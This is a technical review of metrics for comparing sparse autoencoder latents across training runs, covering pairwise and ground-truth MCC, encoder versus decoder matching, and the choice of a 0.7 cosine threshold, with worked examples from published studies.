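When the two dictionaries in a GT-MCC differ in size, the score is divided by the smaller size, which affects what it means. If an SAE has 80 latents and the data have 800 true directions, the formula averages over 80 pairs, so an SAE whose latents all matched true directions exactly would score 1 despite missing the other 720. If the SAE is the larger dictionary, the average covers all the true directions and ignores the surplus latents. GT-MCC thus measures how accurate the latents are in a small SAE, and how well the SAE covers the true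 directions in a large one.

### Two measures with the same name

*Beyond SAEs* uses "MCC" for the mean correlation between the activations of matched latents. It uses "decoder cosine similarity" (DCS) for the mean cosine between their decoder vectors, which Song and colleagues call MCC. The activation version is arguably closer to the original MCC from ICA, which also correlates signals over data.

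On CLIP, the two metrics ranked the same SAEs differently. The table extends the comparison to averages over two vision models and two language models, each with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels.

| Method | Decoder cosine ("MCC" in Song and colleagues) | Activation correlation ("MCC" in *Beyond SAEs*) |
|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 |
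| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 |

MP-SAE again beats TopK on decoder vectors and trails it on activations. Before comparing MCC values from two papers, a reader has to check whether each paper averaged over vectors or over activations. (The abbreviation also stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score for binary classifiers that has nothing to do with matching latents.)

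### Synthetic tests

PW-MCC measures how well two runs agree, but researchers also want to know whether the runs are right. To test whether agreement can stand in for correctness, Song and colleagues generated data from known directions. They drew the directions at random and built each data point by summing $k$ of them with random weights from a normal distribution. They then trained SAEs from five seeds and scored how well the SAEs agreed with each other and how well they matched the known directions.

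| True directions | SAE latents | Active per data point | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 (TopK), 0.63 (standard) | close to GT-MCC for both |
| 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 (TopK) | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 (TopK) | 0.60 |

Each row used 50,000 data points. In the matched test, with 16 latents for 16 directions in 8 dimensions, the TopK SAE recovered the true directions almost perfectly. The standard SAE, which uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, peaked at 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63. For both SAEs, PW-MCC followed GT-MCC during training and ended at a similar value, so Song and colleagues concluded that PW-MCC can replace GT-MCC when the true directions are unknown.

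The standard SAE's result only weakly supports this. In 8 dimensions, the best of 16 random vectors has an average absolute cosine of 0.68 with a given direction, and one-to-one matching lowers the average to about 0.6 (about 0.5 with signed cosines). A score of 0.63 is therefore close to what a random dictionary would get. PW-MCC and GT-MCC also have the same chance level when all the dictionaries are the same size, so the two scores would match here even if PW-MCC carried no information about recovery.

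The data may also have favoured TopK. Half of the normally distributed weights are negative, and a ReLU latent can't have a negative activation, so a ReLU SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder vectors to represent each direction. This one had only as many latents as there were directions. The TopK encoder in the paper's proofs keeps negative values, although the paper also describes TopK as typically following a ReLU. If the trained TopK SAEs kept negative values too, part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.63 comes from the negative weights.

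When the SAE had 160 latents for 80 true directions, PW-MCC understated how well it had recovered them. Song and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because several latents approximate the same direction and the duplicates differ between runs. Suppose there are only two true directions, $g_1$ and $g_2$, at right angles, and each SAE has four latents. Run A learns $g_1$ three times and $g_2$ once, and run B does the reverse. Both runs recover both directions, so their GT-MCC is 1. One-to-one matching between the runs finds one good pair for each direction, but must then pair A's two remaining copies of $g_1$ with B's two remaining copies of $g_2$. Those pairs have similarity 0, so PW-MCC is 0.5.

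The two scores also average over different numbers of latents, the best 80 for GT-MCC and all 160 for PW-MCC. If half of the latents matched at 0.95 between runs and the other half at 0.59, PW-MCC would be 0.77.

Both scores were lower when the SAE had 80 latents for 800 directions, which Song and colleagues interpreted as both metrics being sensitive to the SAE's limited size. Much of each score may be due to chance. In a follow-up with the same numbers of latents and directions, on 20-dimensional data, GT-MCC was 0.742 and PW-MCC was 0.621. A random dictionary of 80 vectors would score about 0.67 against 800 random directions and about 0.53 against another 80 random vectors. Rescaling both results so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1 gives about 0.2 for each. GT-MCC is higher than PW-MCC mainly because each latent has ten times as many candidates to match.

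The follow-up also shows PW-MCC rising without any improvement in recovery. Song and colleagues divided the 800 directions into equal clusters and drew all eight active directions of each data point from one cluster. As the number of clusters increased from one to 100, PW-MCC rose from 0.621 to 0.665, while GT-MCC stayed near 0.74. With 100 clusters, each cluster has only eight directions, so every data point activates a whole cluster. The points from one cluster then form a single Gaussian cloud in eight dimensions, which infinitely many sets of eight directions could produce. (ICA can't separate Gaussian signals for the same reason.) The runs agreed best in this setting, where the data no longer determine the true directions.

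*SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on large artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features, argues more broadly that the synthetic experiments common in SAE research are too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. For MCC, the main problem is their low dimension, which makes the chance level high. By contrast, 16,384 random vectors in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M would score only about 0.14.

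### Whether PW-MCC is a lower bound

Song and colleagues report that in their synthetic experiments PW-MCC served as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC. If that held in general, a PW-MCC of 0.8 between two runs would guarantee that each dictionary matches the truth at 0.8 or better. A single latent is enough to show when this works. Suppose that latents in runs A and B both have a cosine of $c$ with the same true direction $g$, and let $r^A$ and $r^B$ be unit vectors at right angles to $g$ that represent each run's error. The formula for two runs with a shared starting direction then applies with $g$ in place of the start, and the cosine between the two latents is

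$$d^A \cdot d^B = c^2 + (1-c^2)\; r^A \cdot r^B .$$

If the errors are unrelated, the pairwise cosine is about $c^2$, which is less than $c$. Two latents that each match the truth at 0.97 would match each other at about 0.94, so the pairwise score is a lower bound on their match to the truth. But if the errors are identical, the latents match each other perfectly however far they are from the truth. The pairwise cosine exceeds $c$ once $r^A \cdot r^B$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$, which is never more than one half. The lower bound therefore assumes that the two runs make mostly different errors.

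Runs that share their data, design and training recipe can easily produce the same error. If two perpendicular features always occur together at equal strength, each run may learn a single latent halfway between them. The latents from the two runs would have a cosine of 1 with each other but only 0.71 with either true direction.

*Beyond SAEs* measured both scores on its larger synthetic data, here with 3,072 true directions in 768 dimensions. It tested seven methods under four frequency distributions, from uniform to one in which a few directions are much more common than the rest. PW-MCC was higher than GT-MCC in 4 of the 28 combinations, the ReLU SAE and MP-SAE under each of the two most uneven distributions.

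| Method | Frequency falls with rank as | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | rank$^{-0.7}$ | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MP-SAE | rank$^{-0.7}$ | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| ReLU | rank$^{-1}$ | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| MP-SAE | rank$^{-1}$ | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Chance can't explain the agreement between the MP-SAE runs, because random dictionaries of this size would score only about 0.13. The runs had learned similar directions that were mostly wrong. *SynthSAEBench* also finds that MP-SAEs can fail to learn the true features, because they exploit the overlap between directions to improve reconstruction. In three of the four cases, GT-MCC was 0.33 or less, so the bound failed where a researcher would most need a warning.

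For the other five methods, PW-MCC never exceeded GT-MCC at this size. The two scores had a correlation of 0.90 across all the synthetic settings in *Beyond SAEs*, which go up to 12,288 true directions. A low PW-MCC is therefore reasonable evidence of poor recovery when the SAE has no large surplus of latents. A high PW-MCC is weaker evidence of good recovery, because shared errors also raise it.

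Duplicate latents can raise PW-MCC as well as lower it. *Beyond SAEs* trained a version of ConSDL without the penalty that discourages active latents from having similar decoder vectors. Its mean matched cosine was 0.85 on CLIP and 0.84 on Pythia-160M. Removing latents with near-duplicates, at a cosine threshold of 0.6, eliminated 41% and 29% of the latents and lowered the scores to 0.78 and 0.79. Each copy adds another well-matched pair to the average if both runs copy the same well-learned directions, but the copies add poorly matched ones if the runs copy different directions, as in the example with $g_1$ and $g_2$.

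### The uniqueness theorem

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement between runs. They adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2015) about factorising data into a dictionary and sparse activations. Suppose two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ reconstruct the same data exactly, each with at most $k$ active latents per data point. If both satisfy the spark condition and the data are varied enough, then $D'$ is a reordered and rescaled copy of $D$, and the MCC between them is 1. This can hold even when the dictionary has more vectors than dimensions.

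The spark condition requires that two different activation vectors with at most $k$ non-zero entries never give the same reconstruction. Equivalently, every set of $2k$ decoder vectors must be linearly independent. If some set were dependent, moving half of the terms in a weighted sum equal to zero to the other side of the equation would give two different activation vectors with the same reconstruction. Linear independence is possible only if $2k$ is at most the dimension $m$ of the decoder vectors.

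Song and colleagues derive the spark condition from a round-trip property, because training doesn't check the condition directly. The condition holds if the encoder recovers every $k$-sparse activation vector $f$ from its reconstruction $Df$. If two such vectors satisfy $Df = Df'$, the encoder receives the same input for both and must return the same output, so $f = f'$.

The requirement for varied data is much harder to meet. The theorem guarantees that some set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ activation vectors is sufficient, where $n$ is the number of latents. For the matched synthetic test, with $n = 16$ and $k = 3$, this is $3 \times 560^2$, or about 940,000 vectors. Song and colleagues used 50,000, about 90 for each possible set of three directions, and the TopK SAE still reached 0.97, so the theorem's number is evidently not necessary. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, 20 of them active, that number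 is about $10^{133}$, but the training data contained 500 million tokens.

In the first version of their paper, Song and colleagues wrote that the training objective of TopK SAEs directly optimises for the theorem's conditions. In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that reconstruction error and the round-trip property can be checked approximately, but the variety of the data can't. They treated a high PW-MCC on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, without a formal guarantee.

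Real activations may break the conditions in several ways:

- **Exact sparsity.** A TopK SAE always uses at most $k$ latents, but the number of features that a model represents may vary from token to token.
- **Exact reconstruction.** SAEs leave an error. Even ConSDL, with about 110 active latents per token on Pythia-160M, explains 93% of the variance in the activations. Many different dictionaries may fit equally well within the remaining 7%.
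- **Round trip.** A single linear encoder often infers activations poorly even when the dictionary is nearly correct, as the ReLU SAE in *Beyond SAEs* did on synthetic data.
- **Varied data.** Some features may never occur without others. For the parent and child features of Peng and colleagues, two different dictionaries fit the data equally well.

The theorem also does not show that training finds an exact solution, so two runs could stop at different imperfect dictionaries even if only one perfect dictionary exists.

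### The 0.80 on language models

Song and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on two models. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, they used 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they used 65,536 latents and two seeds. The abstract reports a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK, which is a rounded figure for the results on both models.

| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
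|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| P-Anneal | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| Standard | 0.474 | 0.572 |

The table shows the best result for each design rather than a typical one. Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings per design and chose the one with the highest final PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia, that setting was $k = 20$, the lowest of six values ranging up to 640. Five of the seven designs did best on Pythia at the sparsest setting tested, so even sparser settings might score higher.

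Their case for choosing settings this way rests on another synthetic test, with 40 true directions, 40 latents and 8 active directions per data point. GT-MCC was highest when the SAE's $k$ was also 8, and fell steeply for smaller values and more gently for larger ones. The test shows only GT-MCC, so it supports the method only to the extent that GT-MCC and PW-MCC move together. The data had just 8 dimensions, so the spark condition couldn't hold with 8 active directions. The paper warns that a high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean that $k$ is too small and the runs agree on an incomplete set of features.

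For comparison, TopK SAEs in *Beyond SAEs* averaged 0.74 on layer 9 of Pythia-160M, across nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, and 0.67 on CLIP. The large lead of TopK over ReLU designs doesn't recur there either, as the two average 0.73 and 0.74 over the four models. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable. One likely reason for the disagreement is that PW-MCC averages over all latents, including dead ones, and many latents in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs were dead or rarely active.

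### What the mean hides

Two pairs of runs can have the same mean but share different fractions of their latents. Suppose half of the matched latents in one pair have a cosine of 1.0 and the other half 0.2, while all of them in another pair have a cosine of 0.6. Both means are 0.6, but at the usual threshold of 0.7, the runs in the first pair share 50% of their latents and those in the second share none. A researcher could reuse explanations from one run in the other for half of the latents in the first pair, but every match in the second would be doubtful.

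For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues give the number of matched pairs in five ranges of cosine, as part of a test that compares explanations of the latents:

| Cosine between matched decoder vectors | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065–0.113 | 34 | 0.2% |
| 0.113–0.195 | 311 | 1.9% |
| 0.195–0.336 | 975 | 6.0% |
| 0.336–0.580 | 1,423 | 8.7% |
| 0.580–1.000 | 13,640 | 83.3% |

If these two runs have the average score of 0.818, the pairs in the top range have a mean cosine of about 0.91, and the rest average about 0.35. The mean therefore describes few latents well, since most have a close counterpart and about one in six has a poor one.

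Even these counts don't determine the shared fraction, because the top range starts at 0.58. At most 83% of the pairs can reach 0.7. The minimum is about 54%, which occurs when as many of the top pairs as possible fall just short of 0.7 and the rest of them are at 1.0, while the overall mean stays the same. A PW-MCC of 0.818 is therefore compatible with a shared fraction anywhere from 54% to 83%, and only the individual cosines can narrow that range.

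## Matching by encoder or decoder directions

Most of the scores discussed so far compare only decoder vectors. Each latent also has an encoder vector, and two runs can agree far more closely on one than on the other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports the largest gap so far, in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. There, 48% of latents had a close decoder neighbour in another run, but fewer than 2% counted as shared when the encoder vectors also had to match.

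### Why one latent has two different vectors

*Llama Scope* distinguishes an encoder view of a latent, which concerns the inputs that activate it, from a decoder view, which concerns the geometry of the dictionary. The encoder vector has to detect a feature and ignore the rest of the input, while the decoder vector has to reproduce the feature. One vector could do both if all features were orthogonal, but a dictionary with more latents than dimensions contains overlapping directions.

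Suppose a latent has decoder vector $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, and its feature often occurs with another feature in the direction $g = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. If the encoder vector were equal to $d_1$, an input containing only $g$ at strength 2 would give a dot product of 1.2, and the latent could be active although its feature is absent. The encoder vector $e_1 = (1, -0.75, 0)$ avoids this because its dot product with $d_1$ is 1 and its dot product with $g$ is 0, but the cosine between $e_1$ and $d_1$ is only 0.8.

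The more the directions overlap, the larger the angle between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors must be. If the encoder vector is orthogonal to a set of other directions and otherwise as close to its decoder vector as possible, the cosine between the two is $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the share of the decoder vector's squared length that lies in the span of those directions. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.36.

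A single encoder vector cannot reject every other direction, since there are more of them than dimensions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, work out what has to balance instead. The input is the reconstruction plus an error $r$, so $x - c = \sum_j z_j d_j + r$. Substituting this into the formula for an active latent, $z_i = e_i \cdot (x - c) + b_i$, gives

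$$(e_i \cdot d_i - 1)\,z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (e_i \cdot d_j)\,z_j + b_i + e_i \cdot r = 0 .$$

The first term is the latent's response to its own decoder vector, minus the response it should have. The sum is the interference from the other active latents, $b_i$ is the bias, and the last term is the response to the reconstruction error. If the encoder vector equals a unit-length decoder vector, the first term is zero and the other terms have to cancel the interference. A negative bias can cancel it only on average, because the bias is the same for every input.

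With tied weights, no bias and the best possible activations, the only general solution is for latents that are active together to have perpendicular decoder vectors. Loosening those constraints allows overlap. In experiments on Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found that constrained designs reduced overlap between latents that are active together, while freeing the bias, encoder length and encoder direction let more of it remain. A rule that requires encoder vectors to match may therefore reject more latent pairs for some SAE designs than for others, even if their dictionaries agree equally well.

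The encoder vector also depends on which other features the run has learned. Suppose run A learned $d_1$ and $g$, while run B learned $d_1$ and a different neighbour, $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Run B's encoder vector for the first latent is then $(1, 0, -0.75)$. The two latents have identical decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.64.

The formula for two vectors with a shared direction, $c^2 + (1 - c^2)\, r^A \cdot r^B$, also applies here, with the common decoder vector as the shared direction. Now $c$ is each encoder vector's cosine with the decoder vector, and $r^A$ and $r^B$ are the unit vectors along which the encoder vectors depart from it. If $r^A$ and $r^B$ are unrelated, the cosine between the encoder vectors reaches 0.7 only when $c$ is above 0.84. At $c = 0.5$, the median that Neel Nanda found in his replication, $r^A \cdot r^B$ would need to be 0.6. Requiring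 the encoder vectors to match therefore partly tests whether a latent's neighbours also recur.

### Tied initialisation and unit-length decoders

Tied initialisation, a common choice, starts each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in the same direction, and training then moves them apart. Paulo and Belrose initialise their SAEs this way, as does SAEBench, a widely used SAE benchmark. Some SAEs keep the weights tied throughout training, which makes matching by encoder and matching by decoder equivalent.

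The other choice is to hold decoder vectors at length one. This has no direct effect on cosine similarity, which ignores length. But if training penalises the squared length of all the weights, the decoder's contribution to the penalty is constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder.

With tied initialisation, a rule that checks only whether the encoder and decoder matchings agree can count latents as matched between SAEs that have learned nothing. Each latent starts with identical encoder and decoder vectors, so for two untrained SAEs with different seeds, the matrix of encoder cosines equals the matrix of decoder cosines. Each latent therefore gets the same partner under both matchings, and agreement is 100%. Latents that training barely changes may still be counted as matched for the same reason. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 removes the problem, because random vectors almost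 never reach that value at the usual dimensions.

### The two-sided rule of Paulo and Belrose

Paulo and Belrose ran their main comparison on the output of the sixth feedforward layer (MLP) of Pythia-160M. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the model's training corpus, using about 122,000 batches of 32 sequences of 2,049 tokens each. The runs differed only in the seed for their initial weights, and all used tied initialisation and unit-length decoder vectors.

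Paulo and Belrose treat the choice between encoder and decoder vectors as a setting of the method, and they use both to be conservative. They solve the assignment problem once with decoder cosine similarities and once with encoder cosine similarities. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both solutions and its cosine similarity with that partner is at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors.

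By this rule, two runs shared about 13,800 of the 32,768 latents, or 42%. The cosine similarities of matched pairs formed two groups, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated latents. Encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated. Where the encoder and decoder matchings chose different partners, both similarities were usually low, which accounts for the gap between the averages of 0.72 and 0.33.

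The share also depended on where in the model the SAEs were trained. In Pythia-160M, it was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, SAEs on the feedforward layers shared more latents between seeds than SAEs on the residual stream (the running sum that passes from layer to layer), but this did not hold in Pythia.

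Earlier work had found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU rather than TopK. The metric may also have contributed to the high overlap, because Braun and colleagues, whom they cite for this result, compared decoder vectors by nearest neighbour and did not require the encoder vectors to match.

### Why the same setup has two figures

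EleutherAI's earlier blog post reports 53% instead of 42% for what appears to be the same experiment. It describes two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer, trained on 8 billion tokens of the same text in the same order. The two-sided rule and the averages of 0.72 and 0.33 are also the same. The 11-point difference is about 3,600 latents.

The first version of Paulo and Belrose's paper, from January 2025, already has 42%, and neither that version nor the published one mentions the blog post's 53%. The post doesn't explain the difference either. A misprint is unlikely, because the post also states that 47% of the latents had no counterpart in the second SAE, which is consistent with 53%.

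The discrepancy may come from how the threshold was applied. For its plots, the blog post averages each latent's encoder and decoder cosines. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.80 and an encoder cosine of 0.65 averages 0.725, so it would pass a threshold on the average but fail one applied to each cosine. Using the average would raise the share without any change to the SAEs. The team may also have retrained the SAEs between the post and the paper. Neither explanation is confirmed, and 42% is the safer figure to cite because it appears in both versions of the paper.

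The blog post also reports a looser count that ignores the cosines and requires only that the two matchings give a latent the same partner. With 131,000 latents, over 30% still failed, even though tied initialisation favours agreement under this rule. Overlap falls as SAEs grow, so in the smaller SAEs the two matchings probably agreed for about 70% of latents or more. In that case, the cosine threshold alone excluded at least 17% of their latents if the strict share is taken as 53%, or at least 28% if it is taken as 42%.

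### What the encoder requirement contributes

Unlike a simple count of decoder neighbours above 0.7, the two-sided rule pairs latents one to one, requires the encoder cosine to reach 0.7 as well, and requires each latent to have the same partner in both matchings.

For the Pythia-160M SAEs, requiring a latent to have the same partner in both matchings hardly matters. EleutherAI chose the cosine threshold of 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose matchings disagree. Even if half of all latents had different partners in the two matchings, fewer than 0.5% of latents would reach 0.7 on both sides and still fail for that reason. One-to-one pairing also matters little, since the shared fraction was essentially the same when Paulo and Belrose used nearest neighbours instead. The main difference from a decoder-only count is therefore the encoder cosine.

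The same-partner requirement could matter more when a dictionary contains near-duplicates. Suppose two similar latents in run A and two in run B have these decoder and encoder cosines:

$$S_{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.85 \\ 0.85 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.85 \\ 0.85 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Decoder matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total cosine similarity of 1.85, against 1.70 for the opposite pairing. Encoder matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.70 against 1.55. Because the two matchings disagree, neither latent counts as shared, even though every cosine is above 0.7. A simpler rule avoids this by matching on decoder vectors only and then checking the encoder cosines of the same pairs, which here are 0.80 and 0.75.

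The weight-regularization study shows how many matches the full rule can remove. Its SAEs had 1,568 latents and were trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with three seeds compared per setting. The table gives the share of latents with a decoder neighbour above 0.7, the share that pass the two-sided rule, and the second as a percentage of the first. "Tied" settings combine tied initialisation with unit-length decoder vectors.

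| Initialisation | Weight penalty | Decoder neighbour above 0.7 | Shared under the two-sided rule | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | none | 3.57% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Tied | none | 48.28% | 1.74% | 4% |
| Untied | L1 | 4.66% | 3.21% | 69% |
| Tied | L1 | 51.62% | 14.07% | 27% |
| Untied | L2 | 7.38% | 4.91% | 67% |
| Tied | L2 | 42.88% | 12.54% | 29% |

With tied initialisation and no penalty, about 757 latents had a close decoder neighbour, but only 27 were shared. One-to-one pairing could explain this drop only if hundreds of latents had the same few dozen partners, which is unlikely. The row with an L2 penalty on squared weights gives better evidence that the encoder is responsible. Because the decoder vectors have length one, this penalty acts only on the encoder. It lowered the percentage of latents with a close decoder neighbour from 48% to 43%, but raised the shared fraction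 sevenfold.

A likely reason is that noise from the random starting weights remains in the encoder after training. Many pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are blank in almost every example. The gradient of an encoder weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so the weight for a blank pixel stays near its starting value. A decoder weight for the same pixel adds an error whenever the latent is active, so training pushes it towards zero. Two runs can then learn matching decoder vectors while their encoder vectors contain different noise. If the noise makes up 30% of the squared length of both encoder vectors, their cosine cannot exceed about 0.7, even if the rest is identical.

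A weight penalty would shrink this noise, which would explain the jump in the shared fraction. In the paper's images of encoder vectors from the tied SAE without a penalty, randomly chosen latents look noisy and shared latents show clean strokes. This fits the explanation, but the weight-regularization study doesn't test it. Language model activations have no blank pixels, but they vary little along some directions, and encoder weights along these would also receive only small gradients.

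On layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the study compared TopK SAEs with 40 to 320 active latents, again with three seeds. Without a penalty, fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder neighbour above 0.7 and fewer than 2% were shared. With an L2 penalty, about 50% of latents had such a neighbour and about 35% of live latents were shared. If the two percentages refer to the same latents, about 70% of the decoder matches passed the stricter rule, compared with 29% on MNIST under the same type of penalty. Decoder-only overlap therefore can't be converted into two-sided overlap by a fixed factor.

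The two-sided rule also gives very different results for different SAEs. Unpenalised TopK SAEs share 42% of their latents in Paulo and Belrose's experiment on Pythia-160M, but under 2% in this one on Pythia-70M. The two experiments use different models, layers and training recipes. The second also uses absolute cosines, which can only make matching easier. Training length may explain part of the gap, since overlap rises with longer training.

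### Which vector identifies a latent

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a forum post about combining SAEs, uses decoder vectors to decide whether two latents are similar, following a suggestion by Nanda. He reasons that training shapes the encoder weights both to detect a feature and to minimise interference from others, while the decoder weights determine what the latent does to the rest of the model. Once a latent's activation is known, steering with the latent or removing its contribution requires only the decoder vector.

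Encoder vectors can also change more than decoder vectors without affecting the autoencoder's output. Suppose the model's activations never vary along some direction $v$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to an encoder vector and adjusting the bias then leaves the latent's activations unchanged. If the added vector is perpendicular to the encoder vector and equally long, the cosine between the old and new encoder vectors is 0.71, although the two latents behave identically. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the decoder vector would change the reconstruction whenever the latent is active.

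An independent researcher reported results consistent with this in a forum post on GPT-2 small. Matching latents by decoder vectors gave considerably higher matching ratios than matching by encoder vectors in every comparison, whether the seed, the training data or both varied. The researcher attributes the gap to the L1 sparsity penalty, which constrains the encoder more than the decoder. But most of the SAEs used TopK, which needs no such penalty, so interference and leftover noise are more plausible causes.

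This result seems to conflict with EleutherAI's observation that encoder and decoder vectors usually yield the same matchings. Both can be true, because encoder vectors can give almost all latents the same partners as decoder vectors but with much lower cosine similarities. Far fewer latents would then have a nearest neighbour above a fixed cosine threshold with encoder vectors than with decoder vectors.

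The case for matching by encoder directions is that the encoder determines when a latent is active, and people usually explain a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. An explanation carries over to another run only if the matching latent is active on similar texts. The commenter who checked the end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues hoped that encoder vectors would agree between seeds even where decoder vectors didn't, because many changes to a layer's activations don't affect the output that these SAEs learn to preserve. The later comparison across seeds did not support this.

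An encoder cosine is an indirect measure even for this purpose, because it ignores the bias and whether the activations vary along a direction. Two latents with identical encoder vectors and very different biases could be active on 1% and 0.01% of tokens. Their encoder cosine would be 1, but correlating their activations would reveal the difference.

*Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post by another independent researcher, claims that the encoder can fail even when decoders are similar. It compares SAEs from nine Pythia-70M transformers trained with different seeds. The mean maximum cosine between their decoder vectors was 0.91 to 0.93, but an SAE from one transformer often reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting their mean. Rotating the activations first restored most of the accuracy. The post concludes that the transformers represent the same features in spaces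 that differ by a random rotation.

The post's two findings are hard to reconcile, because a random rotation would also apply to the decoder vectors and reduce their cosines to chance level, about 0.2 in 512 dimensions. Such high cosines are possible if the SAEs started from the same weights and changed little, but the post doesn't say whether they did. The problem it describes doesn't arise for two SAEs trained on the same model, because both take their inputs from the same activation space.

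The parent and child features of Peng and colleagues show that neither vector is sufficient by itself. Run A again learns the perpendicular directions $a_1$ ("pet") and $a_2$ ("dog"), both of length one, and run B learns the equivalent pair $a_1$ and $a_2 - \lambda a_1$. To produce the right activations, run A's encoder vectors have to be $a_1$ and $a_2$, while run B's have to be $a_1 + \lambda a_2$ and $a_2$. For $\lambda = 1$ the cosines between the runs are:

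| Latent | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Parent ("pet") | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Child ("dog") | 0.71 | 1.00 |

With $\lambda = 1.1$, the lower value in each row falls to 0.67. At a threshold of 0.7, decoder matching finds only the parent, encoder matching finds only the child, and the two-sided rule finds neither, although the runs describe every input equally well.

A study can avoid choosing between encoder and decoder directions by matching latents once, on the decoder, and publishing both cosines for every pair. Readers could then apply a threshold to either cosine or both, and see which one excludes a latent. Computing the encoder cosine takes one dot product per pair, whereas a separate encoder matching took about eight hours in EleutherAI's setup with 131,000 latents.

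## The similarity threshold and the fraction called shared

Calculating the fraction of shared latents from their matched cosine similarities requires a threshold for counting two latents as the same. Most studies use 0.7. Random vectors almost never reach that similarity at the usual dimensions, but two latents that do can still differ considerably.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. The squared cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. Here that share is 49%, so slightly more than half lies in other directions. If a researcher steers a model with a latent from run B in place of its match in run A, and the two have this cosine, each step of length 1 moves the activations 0.70 units in the intended direction and 0.71 units perpendicular to it.

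Matching at 0.7 is also not transitive. Take the vectors

$$a = (0.70,\ 0.71), \qquad b = (1,\ 0), \qquad c = (0.70,\ -0.71).$$

Both $a$ and $c$ have a cosine of 0.7 with $b$, but their cosine with each other is $0.49 - 0.51 = -0.02$, so they are almost perpendicular. In general, two vectors that each have a cosine of $t$ with a third can have a cosine as low as $2t^2 - 1$ with each other.

| Cut-off $t$ | Angle | Squared length along the match | Lowest cosine between two latents that match the same third |
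|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 36% | −0.28 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 64% | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 0.62 |

The last column gives the worst case. If $a$ and $c$ instead differ from $b$ in unrelated directions, their cosine is about $t^2$. At a cut-off of 0.7 this is 0.49, still too low for a match. A latent in run B can therefore match one latent in run A and another in run C that do not match each other, so the number of latents counted as shared by three runs depends on the starting run. A cut-off of about 0.92 would guarantee that any two latents that match the same third latent have a cosine of at least 0.7 with each other.

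*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* builds a pool of distinct latents from many runs by taking them one at a time and keeping each one whose cosine with every latent already in the pool is below 0.7. The size of the pool can depend on the order in which the latents arrive. Suppose $b$ has a cosine of at least 0.7 with both $a$ and $c$, but the cosine between $a$ and $c$ is below 0.7. The procedure keeps only $b$ if $b$ comes first, but keeps both $a$ and $c$ if $a$ comes first.

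The value 0.7 is also just below $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, above which a latent can't match two perpendicular latents at once. This is because the squared cosines between a unit vector and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. Two such matches are still possible at 0.7, since $0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98$. A cut-off of 0.71 would reject a latent exactly halfway between perpendicular directions for red things and round things, but would accept one that leans slightly towards either.

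### Where the number comes from

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* takes its similarity threshold of 0.7 from *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of how latents change with dictionary size. Peng and colleagues take the same value from Paulo and Belrose, whose paper gives no reason for it. EleutherAI's blog post explains that 0.7 excludes over 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree.

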